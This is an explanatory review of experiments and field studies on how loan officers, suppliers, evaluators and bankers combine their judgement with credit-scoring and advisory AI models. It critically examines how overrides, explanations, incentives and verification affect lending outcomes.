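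MIT Sloan (2024), announcing the results, also reported that combinations of people and AI often fell short on decisions but showed more promise on creative work. Most of the bank tasks discussed here are decisions, and many banks adopt a model because it predicts better than their staff. At those banks, staff and model together will probably do worse than the model alone, unless the staff know something that the model does not.

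The benchmark is demanding because researchers identify the better performer, human or model, after seeing the results. A bank has to choose between its officers and its model beforehand and will sometimes choose wrongly. Using both may still be safer than relying on one alone, even if the combination performs slightly worse than the better of the two.

Research since 2023 has concentrated on how to divide the work. Berger and colleagues tested separate judgements, and Agarwal and colleagues favoured automating the cases in which the AI is confident. Neither result contradicts the average found by Vaccaro and colleagues, because giving a person advice is only one way to combine people with AI.

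### Loans and company reports

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online workers to predict, with help from a risk score, whether borrowers would default and whether criminal defendants would fail if released before trial. They varied how participants saw and used the score. Some versions improved predictions, but participants could not accurately judge the score's performance or their own in any version. Participants also did not rely on the score more when it performed better.

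*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports a later experiment that separated predictions from decisions. Participants considered applications for government home-improvement loans, under a programme meant to help people as well as avoid defaults. Seeing a risk score made them more averse to risk, so they granted less aid. A score can therefore improve an officer's estimate of the chance of default and still lead to worse decisions, if it also leads the officer to give default more weight than the lender's policy does.

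These participants had never spoken to a borrower. Dietvorst and colleagues gave people exactly the facts that the model used, which makes the comparison fair but leaves people nothing to add. Amin and colleagues' theory predicts that pairing a person with a model is never the best choice when their evidence overlaps that much. Results from strangers reading identical data can't show how useful an officer's knowledge is when she has known a client for ten years.

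The experiment in *Bias in the Loop* is closer to an investment analyst's work. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure presented as the AI's reading of the table. The researchers had written the figures and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables. Four of the last seven figures were wrong.

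Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. As the researchers expected, the extra work made people less likely to reject figures. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. The researchers found no difference in accuracy when they adjusted for participants' characteristics.

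Many lenders require an officer to write a justification for each override. The emissions experiment suggests that this requirement deters good overrides as well as bad ones. Whether it helps the lender depends on how many of its officers' overrides are mistakes. If most are, as Reviewer B's were in the earlier example, discouraging all overrides is an improvement.

The experiment also offered half of the participants a bonus, but this had no meaningful effect on accuracy. This is a weak test of the theory that reviewers need higher pay to inspect a good model's output. The bonus was £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants, an average of 7.5 pence per person. Four of the last seven figures were wrong, so checking was worthwhile even without a bonus. The task may also have been too hard for extra effort to help. People caught 82% of spelling mistakes and swapped digits, but only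 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Someone who rejected all of the last seven figures without reading them would have scored 57%.

People who were sceptical of AI did better because they accepted fewer wrong figures. This may not justify choosing a bank's reviewers by attitude. The study measured attitudes but did not assign them, so something else about sceptical people could explain their accuracy. Scepticism was also especially useful in this task because most of the AI's figures were wrong. Sceptics rejected more of the correct figures too, which would do far more harm with a model that is right 99% of the time.

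### Directing attention

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Dell'Acqua had recruiters assess job applicants with AI recommendations of differing quality. As the theory predicted, recruiters with the better AI worked less carefully and judged applicants less accurately than those with the weaker AI. The recruiters were professionals doing a version of their usual work, so the result is harder to dismiss than one from students. Still, they were hired for a study and did not have to work with the people they selected.

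An AI system can also direct a person's attention without recommending anything. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, the AI showed players the best move at certain critical moments (an "action signal"). In others, it marked the same moments as important but left players to find the move themselves (an "attention signal"). Players also played some games without help.

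Both kinds of signal gave better results than no help. Action signals improved the move itself more, but players then took longer over the moves that followed and made more mistakes. Attention signals led players to think for longer, and their later moves improved as well. Expert players gained over 70% as much from attention signals as from action signals, but weaker players benefited less, presumably because knowing that a position is critical is little use to someone who can't find the right move.

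Poulidis and colleagues attribute the later mistakes to reduced effort and a broken train of thought, and suggest that a loan officer who grows used to recommendations may struggle without them. In chess, the mistakes could also occur because the best move may lead to a position that the player would never have chosen and does not know how to play. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that a strong chess program's recommendations are based on equally strong moves following them, which a person may not find.

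The two explanations have different consequences for finance. If the problem is lost effort, a loan officer who follows a recommendation on one file could become careless with the next. If the problem is unfamiliar positions, the loan officer is not at risk when files are separate, because one borrower's loan does not change the next borrower's application. An investment manager would still be at risk, because a model might recommend an options trade that makes sense only if someone adjusts it correctly every day, and she might not know how.

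A fraud alert is an attention signal. It may help an analyst with the flagged payment, but the cockpit experiments suggest that she may watch unflagged payments less closely because the alerts exist. Too many false alerts create a separate problem. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, note that earlier experiments found different effects from misses and false alarms on compliance (acting when a machine gives a warning) and reliance (trusting it when it gives none). A bank that changes how readily its fraud model raises alerts may therefore change how analysts treat both alerts and unflagged payments.

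The frequency of errors matters too. The cockpit aid failed on 12 events in 100, and students still missed many of its failures. A good fraud or credit model might fail on one case in several hundred. Observing many such failures would take thousands of cases, so short studies usually make errors far more common than they are at work. This gives participants more reason to stay alert than a bank's reviewers have, so they probably catch a larger share of errors than the reviewers would.

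### Small stakes and short sessions

Skitka's students took part for course credit, and Dietvorst's laboratory participants could earn up to $10 for accuracy. A loan officer may lose a promotion or a job over a bad approval. Fear of this might make the officer check the model more carefully, or it might make him follow the model, because a default is easier to defend if the score was good. Experiments with stakes this small can't settle which effect is stronger.

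Sessions are also short. Participants in the emissions experiment spent about nine minutes on the ten tables. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of advice from algorithms, mostly in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the tool. They propose measuring four effects, which can be illustrated with an invented example.

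| A loan officer who... | Right decisions per 100 |
|---|---|
| has never had the tool | 80 |
| uses it for the first time | 88 |
| has used it for six months and still has it | 84 |
| has used it for six months and has just lost it | 74 |

The immediate effect is the gain from first use, here 88 − 80 = +8. The habituation effect is the change that comes with continued use, here 84 − 88 = −4. Adding them gives the global effect, the difference between always having the tool and never having it:

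global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect = 8 − 4 = +4

The skilling effect compares an officer who has just lost the tool with one who never had it, here 74 − 80 = −6. It matters when the system fails, and it also measures the lost practice that worried Bainbridge.

In this example, a single-session experiment would measure the gain of 8, which is twice the lasting benefit. Habituation can also increase the benefit, since an officer might ignore the tool at first and gradually learn which of its recommendations to trust. A short experiment would then understate the benefit.

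A longer study can still give the wrong answer if each officer sees the advice on a random half of her files, because her experience with the tool may affect her decisions on the other half. If this partial use changed her habits as much as full use would, the study would compare 84 with 74 and report a gain of 10, when the true global effect is 4.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people and dates together. Some officers would have the tool throughout the trial, some would never have it, and the rest would start using it or lose it on different, randomly chosen dates. Comparing these groups at the same point in time separates the four effects. The method assumes that the tool stays the same, so a bank would have to freeze its model for the length of the trial, which may be hard if an outside supplier updates it.

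## Field experiments with lenders and bank advisers

A field experiment assigns people to groups at random, as a laboratory experiment does, but takes place in a working business, where lenders have real money at stake and may have dealt with a borrower for years. Researchers have run such experiments with suppliers who sell goods on credit, evaluators of loan applications, and advisers at a German savings bank. In all three, people could change a model's output, but what they added differed.

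### A slider for suppliers

Many companies offer trade credit, which lets business customers take goods now and pay later. The supplier is then a lender and has to decide how much each customer may owe. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 suppliers that bought credit scores from Credit2B, a company that pools its members' payment records. Credit2B uses a neural network, a model that learns patterns from past data, to predict whether a customer will pay on time. It turns the prediction into a score and a recommended credit line, which averaged about $92,000.

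Some suppliers required their staff to follow the recommended line strictly, while others allowed limited departures or asked for a senior manager's approval. In a survey before the experiment, one supplier praised the scores for well-established companies but said they fell short for certain clients it had built a rapport with.

On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave a random half of the suppliers a slider for each customer. The slider started at the model's credit line, and staff could move it towards "Conservative" or "Aggressive". Credit2B told them by email and webinar to use it when they had private information about a customer. The other suppliers saw no change, and neither group knew it was in an experiment.

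Credit2B did not store the slider positions, so Costello and colleagues compared what each customer owed with the credit line the model recommended. Before the experiment, the average gap was about 51% of the recommended line in both groups. It then grew by 18 percentage points more among suppliers with the slider. When the researchers compared suppliers of the same customer in the same month, the difference was 13 points. The control group already departed widely from the model's recommendations, so the experiment compares more discretion with less and has no group in which the model decided alone.

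Suppliers with the slider did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and moved credit from customers with the safest scores to customers with weaker ones. Their notes offer some evidence that they were acting on knowledge about the customers. Staff had recorded a comment about the customer in 18% of the cases with large departures from the model and 6% of those with small ones. One note in Credit2B's files records a rumour that a customer had lost its own largest customer. Another contains an email from a customer's employee admitting that the company is short of cash but promising that it will eventually pay.

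### Where the adjustments helped

Costello and colleagues judged the adjustments by comparing each supplier's lending in December with how its customers paid in January and February. A supplier with useful private information should have extended more credit to customers whose payments were about to improve. The researchers also tracked scores from Experian, a credit bureau whose model does not use Credit2B's lending data.

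The table shows the change among suppliers with the slider minus the change among those without it. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Customers | Share of credit becoming overdue (percentage points) | Experian score (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.0 | +2.8 |
| Private companies without social media accounts | −17.8 | +3.9 |
| Private companies with social media accounts | −4.5* | +1.0* |
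| Companies with publicly traded shares | −1.3* | +0.4* |
| Companies with an above-median number of suppliers | +24.9* | −0.8* |

The gains were concentrated among private companies with no account on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. Such companies publish very little, so a supplier who talks to them every month is likely to have information that the model lacks. This fits Amin and colleagues' theory, in which people add most when their evidence overlaps least with the model's. But these companies made up only about 11% of the private-company observations in the analysis of credit lines.

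Costello and colleagues conclude that models can now use public information, such as social media, that once gave a well-informed lender an advantage. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because suppliers did not clearly use the slider more for private companies with social media accounts, so there were few extra adjustments to evaluate. The result therefore can't show whether extra adjustments would have helped with those customers.

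The gains may also come from low scores recovering by themselves, rather than from private information. Suppliers with the slider moved credit to customers with weaker scores, and unusually low scores often recover. Their portfolios could therefore improve even if nobody had foreseen which customers would recover. A study could test this by checking whether, among customers with the same score in December, those who received extra credit did better than the rest.

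The researchers had not registered their customer groups in advance, which raises the risk of finding a pattern by chance. As a check, they used a machine-learning method to search for the customers whose credit lines the slider changed most. It selected private companies with at most one social media account and at least four suppliers. This supports their account of where suppliers used discretion, but is weaker evidence of where discretion helped. Costello served on Credit2B's advisory board.

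### A model with one goal

When many suppliers competed for a customer, extra discretion seemed to worsen credit quality. Relative to the control group, the share of credit becoming overdue rose by about 25 points, although this was significant only at the 10% level, and Credit2B's own score for these customers fell by a statistically significant 1.2 points. Sales orders also increased more for suppliers with the slider. Costello and colleagues suggest that these suppliers were knowingly accepting more risk to win business.

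Credit2B trained its model to predict on-time payment, but a supplier also wants to make sales. Suppose a supplier earns $30 on every $100 of goods it sells on credit and loses $70 if the customer never pays. A customer who uses a $50,000 credit line and has a 5% chance of default brings an expected profit of

95% × $15,000 − 5% × $35,000 = $12,500

A rival then offers the customer better terms. The supplier responds by raising the line to $80,000, and the customer buys more, but the chance of default rises to 8%. The expected profit is now

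92% × $24,000 − 8% × $56,000 = $17,600

The override worsened the supplier's credit quality but gained it $5,100. Anyone who judged it only by repayment, the model's measure, would call it a mistake. The opposite happened in the earlier lending example, where an officer's overrides increased the number of right decisions but lost the bank money.

Letting staff override the model is one way to account for a goal that the model leaves out. The supplier could instead estimate the profit on extra sales and include it when setting the credit line. This may be safer if staff have goals of their own, such as a commission on sales, because they could use the slider to approve customers who will never pay.

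The experiment is weak evidence that suppliers made this trade profitably, because it did not measure profit. The order data covered all of each supplier's customers together, so the increase in orders may not have come from the customers for whom suppliers competed. The paper reports a 68% increase, but its estimate is on a logarithmic scale and converts to about 97%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 4% to 270%. It would also be surprising for orders to nearly double within two months when total lending had not grown, unless the new orders had yet to turn into credit.

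The fall in credit quality is also uncertain. Overdue credit rose by 25 points for customers with many suppliers and fell by 5 points for customers with few. The overall change should normally lie between these two figures, but it was a fall of 13 points. Both separate estimates are imprecise, so chance could explain the mismatch, but it could also explain the apparent rise in overdue credit among customers with many suppliers.

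### Showing the model's reasons

A supplier who has heard a rumour has information that the model lacks, but a loan evaluator who has only the applicant's file needs another way to tell when the model is wrong. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) tested whether seeing the model's reasons would help. Evaluators and the model assessed loan applications together under four conditions, with limited or rich information about the applicant and with the model's reasons shown or hidden.

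Evaluators and algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, although the size of the advantage varied between the four conditions. Vaccaro and colleagues did not find this complementarity on average in laboratory experiments.

Lu explained in an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible. The gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Showing evaluators the reasons did not substantially change how often they overrode the algorithm, but more of their overrides were right. This made them more like Reviewer A in the earlier example than Reviewer B, who overrode just as often. A supervisor who tracked only the override rate would have missed the improvement.

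The evaluators' most useful clue was what Wang and colleagues call algorithm self-contradiction, where the factors the algorithm highlights seem inconsistent with one another or with the case. For example, a model might recommend refusing an applicant and list her low debts, steady job and clean repayment record as the main reasons, although all three normally favour approval. The evaluator may not know whether the model has learned a strange pattern or someone entered her income wrongly, but he has good reason to examine the file closely.

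Wang and colleagues found that differences between how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but did not improve the results. For example, an officer who gives income more weight than the model does will disagree with it on many files, but he can't tell from his general view of income which of those files the model got wrong.

Lu also said that disagreement helped only up to a point, and that too much of it made decisions worse. One would expect this with an accurate model, because an evaluator who keeps overriding it after finding its obvious mistakes will mostly change right answers to wrong ones.

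According to Lu, the combination reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing bad approvals. This helps applicants who would have repaid, but it may not help the lender, because an increase in bad approvals too small to be statistically significant can still be expensive.

Contradictory reasons may simply be more common when the model is uncertain. If so, a lender could get some of the same benefit by flagging low-confidence cases, without explaining anything. But a flag would not help with mistakes the model makes confidently, whereas an evaluator might still notice that the reasons for a confident refusal make no sense.

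### Information to check the reasons against

Reasons may be of little use to an evaluator who has nothing to check them against. Lu and Zhang studied this in a separate field experiment with a large Asian microloan company, reported in *1 + 1 > 2?*. Some evaluators saw 12 items about each applicant, such as income and home ownership. Others saw about 60 more, including online shopping, phone use, spending on gaming cards and how often the applicant visited places such as malls and hospitals.

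W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025), an article about the research, reports these default rates:

| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| The company, before it introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Evaluators alone, with the larger set of data | 10.6% |
| AI alone, with the larger set of data | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with the AI and its reasons, with the larger set of data | 3.1% |

Evaluators improved on the machine's decisions only when they had both the extensive information and explanations of those decisions.

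Lu and Zhang argue that seeing the AI's reasons together with a larger set of data made people think more actively. The AI treated online gaming as an important sign of creditworthiness, and since men are more likely to play, this put women at a disadvantage. Evaluators who saw the AI's reasons tended to reconsider such cases, which reduced the gender gap. The larger set of data probably helped by giving them other facts to use in place of gaming. An evaluator with only the 12 basic items might doubt that gaming was relevant but have little other information to judge by.

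The result challenges Amin and colleagues' theory, because the evaluators improved on the AI although both had the same data. But in the theory, the person sees only the model's estimate. Someone who can also see how the model reached it may find a flaw in the reasoning without any new facts about the borrower.

The drop in the default rate from 5.2% with the AI alone to 3.1% with evaluators and the AI together is clear evidence of better judgement only if the approval rates were similar. The default rates do not show how many applicants were refused. Suppose that, out of 1,000 applicants, the AI alone approves 700, of whom about 36 default, while the evaluators and the AI together approve only 500, of whom about 16 default. The lender avoids 20 defaults but loses 180 borrowers who would have repaid. If a default costs nine times as much as a repaid loan earns, the lower default rate brings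 no extra profit.

Explanations can also do harm. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which people adjusted their decisions too far towards an AI's predictions and performed worse, especially when the predictions came with explanations. An explanation can make wrong advice more convincing to someone who does not examine it. A lender that wants evaluators to look for contradictions has to give them the time and information to do so.

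### Advice with a banker's approval

Yang and colleagues ran an experiment with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering a new product that let customers invest in personal loans. In the first stage, the researchers built a machine-learning model to produce investment advice. Bankers saw the model's advice and made the final decision on what to recommend.

The bankers changed the AI's advice significantly, but its average quality did not fall, so their good and bad changes must have roughly balanced out. If the advice was mostly good, random changes would have made it worse. In that case, the bankers could tell to some extent where it was weak, but not well enough to improve it overall.

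In the second stage, the researchers approached customers who were visiting a branch and gave them money to invest. The customers rated the risk of the available loans and made a first decision about each. The researchers then randomly gave them advice from one of three sources before they made their final decisions:

- the AI alone
- a banker working with AI
- a banker working with AI, described to the customer as a banker's advice

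Customers followed advice more closely when they knew a banker and an AI had produced it together than when it came from the AI alone. The difference was larger for riskier investments. Because the advice was good, following it more closely left customers better off financially.

One possible explanation is that customers expected a banker and an AI to give better advice together than either would alone. If so, they should have followed the joint advice more closely than advice they believed came from a banker alone. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in how closely customers followed the two.

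The branch experiment can't fully separate the effect of the banker's presence from the effect of the banker's changes, because customers who received the AI's advice got different recommendations from those who received the bankers' version. The researchers could have solved this by adding a fourth group that received the bankers' version without knowing that a banker was involved. They decided against it because hiding the bankers' role could have been unethical.

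Yang and colleagues investigated the cause further in an online experiment. It drew on a theory of persuasion in which people either weigh the content of a message or respond to cues such as who it comes from, and rely more on the cues when they are uncertain. The results suggested that people followed the joint advice because of emotional trust, meaning that they felt more comfortable relying on a source that included a banker. There was no evidence that they followed it because they judged its content to be better. Emotional trust would also explain why the effect was larger for riskier investments.

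### Good and bad advice

Comfort makes customers more likely to follow advice whether or not it is sound. The effect on customers can be written as

average gain per customer = share who follow the advice × gain from following it

Suppose 40% of customers follow the AI's advice and 55% follow the same advice from a banker. If following it earns a customer an extra €100, the banker's involvement raises the average gain across all customers from €40 to €55, but if following it costs a customer €100, the average loss rises by the same amount.

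Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a banker's final say can reduce customers' aversion to algorithms "for better or worse". The advice in their experiment was good, so the experiment shows the benefit. Researchers could test for harm by including some poor advice in an online experiment with small stakes. If people followed the poor advice more often when they believed a banker had approved it, emotional trust would be a risk as well as a benefit. If they became more selective and rejected only the poor advice, the concern about harm would be mistaken.

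Customers also can't see how carefully a banker has checked the advice, so a banker who approves every recommendation without reading it may reassure them as much as one who spends an hour on each. This weakens the bank's incentive to pay for careful review. The problem is worse if the bank earns a fee when customers buy, since it then profits from their confidence even when the investment is bad for them.

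The effect may be smaller elsewhere. People who visit a branch probably feel more comfortable with bankers than people who bank only by phone. The customers were also investing money the researchers had given them, and might have examined the advice more closely if they were risking their own savings.

### Three contributions, three measures

| | Suppliers | Loan evaluators | Bankers |
|---|---|---|---|
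| Study | Costello and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
| What people added | Private knowledge of customers | Scrutiny of the model's reasons | Reassurance for customers |
| What the researchers varied | Whether staff could adjust credit lines with a slider | How much information evaluators had, and whether they saw the reasons | Who produced the advice, and what customers were told about it |
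| Main outcomes | Late payments, credit scores and sales orders | Bad approvals and wrongful rejections | How closely customers followed the advice, and their financial gain |

Who seems useful depends on which outcome is measured. The bankers did not improve the quality of the advice, and a bank that judged them on that alone might reasonably have removed them. Their value was visible only because the researchers also measured what customers did next. Similarly, the suppliers who competed for customers seem careless when judged by late payment, but might seem shrewd if judged by profit.

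The suppliers and evaluators also need different remedies. Only the suppliers clearly had private information about borrowers. A supplier may know, for example, that a customer has just lost its largest buyer. Showing the supplier the model's reasons would not add that information to the model, so the supplier needs a way to change the credit line. A slider would be little help to an evaluator who has no outside knowledge and can't see why the model refused an applicant.

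A lender could combine the two, which might also reduce the double counting that Amin and colleagues describe. If an officer could see that a borrower's late payments had already lowered the score, he would know not to lower it again for the same reason. He could then adjust only for facts the model lacked, such as what the borrower told him on the phone.

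## Loan records: when overrides help and when they hurt

Lenders' files cover far more decisions than most experiments, and the loans are real. But the files don't record what would have happened if the officer had followed the model, which a researcher has to know to judge an override.

### The loan nobody made

Suppose a model would approve 800 applicants. An officer reviews them and refuses 100. Of the 700 who receive loans, 35 (5%) default. As before, a repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and a default costs it 9. Whether the officer's refusals helped depends on how many of the 100 would have defaulted, which the bank never learns.

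| Assumed default rate among the 100 refused | What lending to them would have earned | Effect of the refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, the same as the approved borrowers | 95 − 45 = +50 | Cost the bank 50 |
| 20%, because the officer noticed real problems | 80 − 180 = −100 | Saved the bank 100 |

When a loan officer overrides the model and refuses an applicant, the bank's files don't show whether that applicant would have repaid. Researchers who assume that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones may overestimate the model, because they ignore anything the officer learned about the applicants. Assuming instead that the officer's suspicions were correct can make the officer's judgment look better than it was.

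When a loan officer approves an applicant the model would refuse, the bank learns whether the borrower repays, but the researcher must still guess what the bank would otherwise have done with the money.

### A lender that brought its officers back

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. Its loan officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. A regulatory cap on interest rates then limited what the lender could charge risky borrowers, and the AI rejected so many applicants that the business could not grow. The lender hired new officers and gave them the final say.

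The AI uses over 20,000 variables, including central-bank credit records. It recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long, and it lists terms even when it recommends refusal. A loan officer then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application, and makes the decision.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them. The table gives averages per loan in Chinese yuan (CNY). The profit figures come from the 2026 version of the research.

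| | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | CNY 126,947 | CNY 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | CNY 12,109 (estimated) | CNY 13,153 |

By this estimate, officers added CNY 1,044 in profit per loan, an increase of about 9%. They raised profit on 57% of the loans. Their mistakes tended to lose more than their successes gained, because a borrower who repays earns the lender modest interest, while one who defaults can cost it much of the loan.

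### What the estimate assumes

The officers' profit comes from actual payments, but Chen and colleagues had to estimate the AI's profit by scaling each borrower's actual borrowing and repayments in proportion to the credit limit the AI had recommended.

In a worked example from Chen and colleagues, the AI recommended a limit of CNY 100,000 at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000, and the lender earned 5,933. Chen and colleagues assume that the borrower would have drawn half as much with half the limit, so they credit the AI with a profit of 3,491 on a loan of 50,000. On that assumption, the officer seems to have gained the lender CNY 2,442.

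But this borrower never needed more than the AI would have allowed him. If he had drawn the same CNY 100,000 on the AI's terms, the same method would give the lender a profit of CNY 6,982, and the officer's decision would have cost the lender CNY 1,049.

Chen and colleagues consider that alternative unreasonable because people tend to borrow more when they have a higher limit. They are probably right about many borrowers, since borrowers draw on their credit four times on average. Still, they mostly measure the effect of lending more. Differences in the loan amount and controls for the month, industry and officer account for 37% of the variation in the officers' contribution. Adding the interest rate, the term and whether the AI had recommended refusal raises this only to 42%.

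The loans that the AI advised against are harder to handle. In the December 2025 version, Chen and colleagues assumed that the AI would have charged these borrowers the rate it listed for them. In the 2026 version, they used the average rate on loans approved in the previous month, reasoning that the company would have lent the money to somebody else. This change reversed the headline:

| Rate assumed for loans the AI advised against | AI's estimated profit | Officers' profit | Officers' contribution |
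|---|---|---|---|
| The rate the AI listed | CNY 13,377 | CNY 13,153 | −CNY 223 |
| The previous month's average | CNY 12,109 | CNY 13,153 | +CNY 1,044 |

The newer assumption is more realistic about the interest rate, since many of these borrowers might have turned down the AI's high rates. But it combines other borrowers' interest rate with the repayments of the borrower the AI advised against. Suppose the AI advises against a loan but lists a limit of CNY 50,000. The officer lends CNY 100,000, and the borrower repays nothing. The estimate counts a loss of CNY 50,000 against the AI, although following its advice would have avoided the loss. If the borrower repays in full, the estimate counts the profit in the AI's favor, although it opposed the loan. A consistent comparison would use other borrowers' default rate as well as their interest rate.

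The estimate also assumes that each borrower would have been as likely to default on the AI's terms as on the officers'. The AI's loans were smaller, but its higher rates and shorter terms can make the monthly payment larger. A borrower repaying the average loan in equal instalments would owe about CNY 8,700 a month on the AI's terms and about CNY 7,600 on the officers'. The officers did better than the estimate suggests if the AI's higher payments would have pushed some borrowers into default, but worse if some borrowers defaulted because the officers lent them more.

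Even if the gain of CNY 1,044 is correct, the officers earned it by approving CNY 34,899 more credit per loan than the AI recommended, which is about 3 yuan for every extra 100 yuan of credit. On the AI's terms, 100 yuan of credit would have earned about 9.5 yuan. A lender with plenty of cheap funding would still want the extra profit, but one with limited funds might earn more by lending to additional customers on terms closer to the AI's.

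### When officers added or lost money

The officers' average contribution is uncertain, but Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to know when officers did better or worse. They compared loans made in different circumstances. This comparison is less sensitive to an error in the AI's estimated profit, as long as the error is similar across circumstances.

The table shows how much the officers' contribution per CNY 100,000 borrowed differed from their contribution on other loans. It also shows each half of the year separately, because on 1 July 2024 the company began to evaluate officers on two equally weighted measures, the number of loans they approved and the default rate of their loans over the previous 12 months. An asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

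| Circumstance | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | +366 | +263* | +479 |
| Comment mentioned business prospects | +215 | +22* | +466 |
| Comment mentioned family support | +460 | +204* | +787 |
| Comment explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +440 | +404 | +483 |
| Client or acquaintance had referred the borrower | +219 | +267 | +154* |
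| Officer and borrower came from the same province | −998 | −1,569 | −306* |
| Application came through an employee in a remote region | −596 | −884 | −203* |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | −700 | −597 | −937 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1,465 | −1,324 | −1,718 |
| Officer requested documents the AI had already processed | −481 | −353 | −737 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | −233 | −1* | −603 |
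| Officer approved the loan around a public holiday | −385 | −221* | −846 |

Loan officers' notes show how soft information can improve decisions. One officer noted that a client who processed food had a son willing to help pay the interest. Another wrote that a client with a pending court case was the plaintiff, whereas a model that counts lawsuits might treat him like a defendant.

Personal ties and targets had the opposite effect. The company displayed every officer's approvals in real time on a large screen in the officers' meeting room. An officer who had fallen behind could catch up by approving weaker applications or spending less time on each one.

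After July, the loss associated with shared origins shrank by about four-fifths, and comments about family support and business prospects predicted profit better. Officers who knew that defaults would count against them may have been less generous to people from home. But the loss from being behind colleagues grew. Half of the evaluation still rewarded the number of approvals, and officers now had to worry about quality as well. Losses at peak hours appeared only in the second half of the year, perhaps because deciding more carefully was more tiring.

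The study had no comparison group without the new policy, so other changes, such as the officers' six extra months of experience, could explain some of the result. Chen and colleagues also excluded about a quarter of the year's approved loans because they had not matured, which probably removed more long loans from the second half than from the first.

The explanation for the largest loss in the table is also uncertain. In the 2025 version, Chen and colleagues treated loans from other lenders as a sign of a complex application that demands more of an officer's attention. In the 2026 version, they treated the same measure as a sign of algorithm aversion, reasoning that AI is better at such cases, so an officer who departs from it is ignoring a better recommendation. A simpler explanation is that borrowers with several debts default more often. Officers usually lent more than the AI recommended,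 so they would lose more on such borrowers even if they respected its recommendations and were paying full attention.

The evidence that overrides hurt is more robust than the evidence that they help. When Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would draw the same amount under a lower limit, most of the gains from soft information were no longer statistically significant, but the losses from shared origins, remote applications, falling behind and other debts remained. In another check, which compared the officers' profit with the AI's on a logarithmic scale, the effect of shared origins disappeared but the other three remained.

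These circumstances, together with the month, industry and officer, account for only 3% of the variation in the officers' contribution. The company could use the findings to change its targets or working hours, but not to predict which individual overrides will lose money.

### Verification at LendingClub

Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026), in *Second Opinions*, looked for a natural experiment instead of estimating profit on loans that were never made. LendingClub, a large US platform for loans between individuals, priced loans with an algorithm and sent some borrowers to staff for verification. According to Woo and colleagues, the platform chose some of these borrowers at random, even when they did not need extra review. The researchers compared verified and unverified borrowers from 2007 to 2020 who had identical observable credit profiles.

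Verified borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates. The increases predicted default even after controlling for the rate that the algorithm had assigned. If the staff caused these increases, they had recognised risk that the algorithm missed.

A higher rate can also cause a default by making the loan harder to repay. To separate this effect from existing risk, Woo and colleagues used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding as an outside source of variation in rates. They concluded that the increases mainly reflected risk that was already there. Their method works only if the shock affected defaults through interest rates alone. That may not hold, because a platform short of investors might also change which borrowers it accepts.

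A more basic doubt is whether verification was random. According to Woo and colleagues, LendingClub selected some borrowers at random and reviewed others because it considered a review necessary, so the verified group would include both. *FedIncome* (2026), which uses LendingClub's public data for 2007 to 2018, lists three categories: verified income, a verified source of income, and no verification. These categories show how thoroughly staff checked the income but not why they checked it.

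Matching borrowers on their credit profiles helps only if the profiles contain everything that influenced the selection. LendingClub may have used information missing from the public data, such as a warning from its own fraud checks. If that information both raised the algorithm's rate and triggered verification, verified borrowers would pay more and default more often even if the staff had contributed nothing.

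Random selection would not be enough either, because borrowers could drop out afterwards. A course submission on a Harvard website cites a 2010 case study in which half of the pre-approved borrowers who needed verification did not respond and so failed it. These borrowers are missing from the public data, which contain only funded loans.

Suppose LendingClub randomly selects 100 of 200 similar borrowers for verification, and 10 in each hundred would default. Half of the selected borrowers leave, mostly reliable people who have found a cheaper loan elsewhere, and only 2 of those 50 would have defaulted. The 50 who stay include 8 future defaulters, or 16%, compared with 10% among the unverified. Verification would then predict default even though the staff had noticed nothing. If the people who left were mostly liars, the staff would instead look less perceptive than they were.

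LendingClub could settle this by comparing everyone it selected at random with everyone it did not, including those who never received a loan. It would need its original selection records and, for those who dropped out, credit records showing how they repaid other lenders.

Woo and colleagues also argue that staff saw the same information as the algorithm but processed it differently. This would challenge Amin and colleagues' theory, in which people help by having different evidence. But *FedIncome* lists pay stubs, tax returns and bank statements as the documents used to verify income. An employee who reads a pay stub has information that the algorithm didn't have, because the algorithm used the borrower's own figure.

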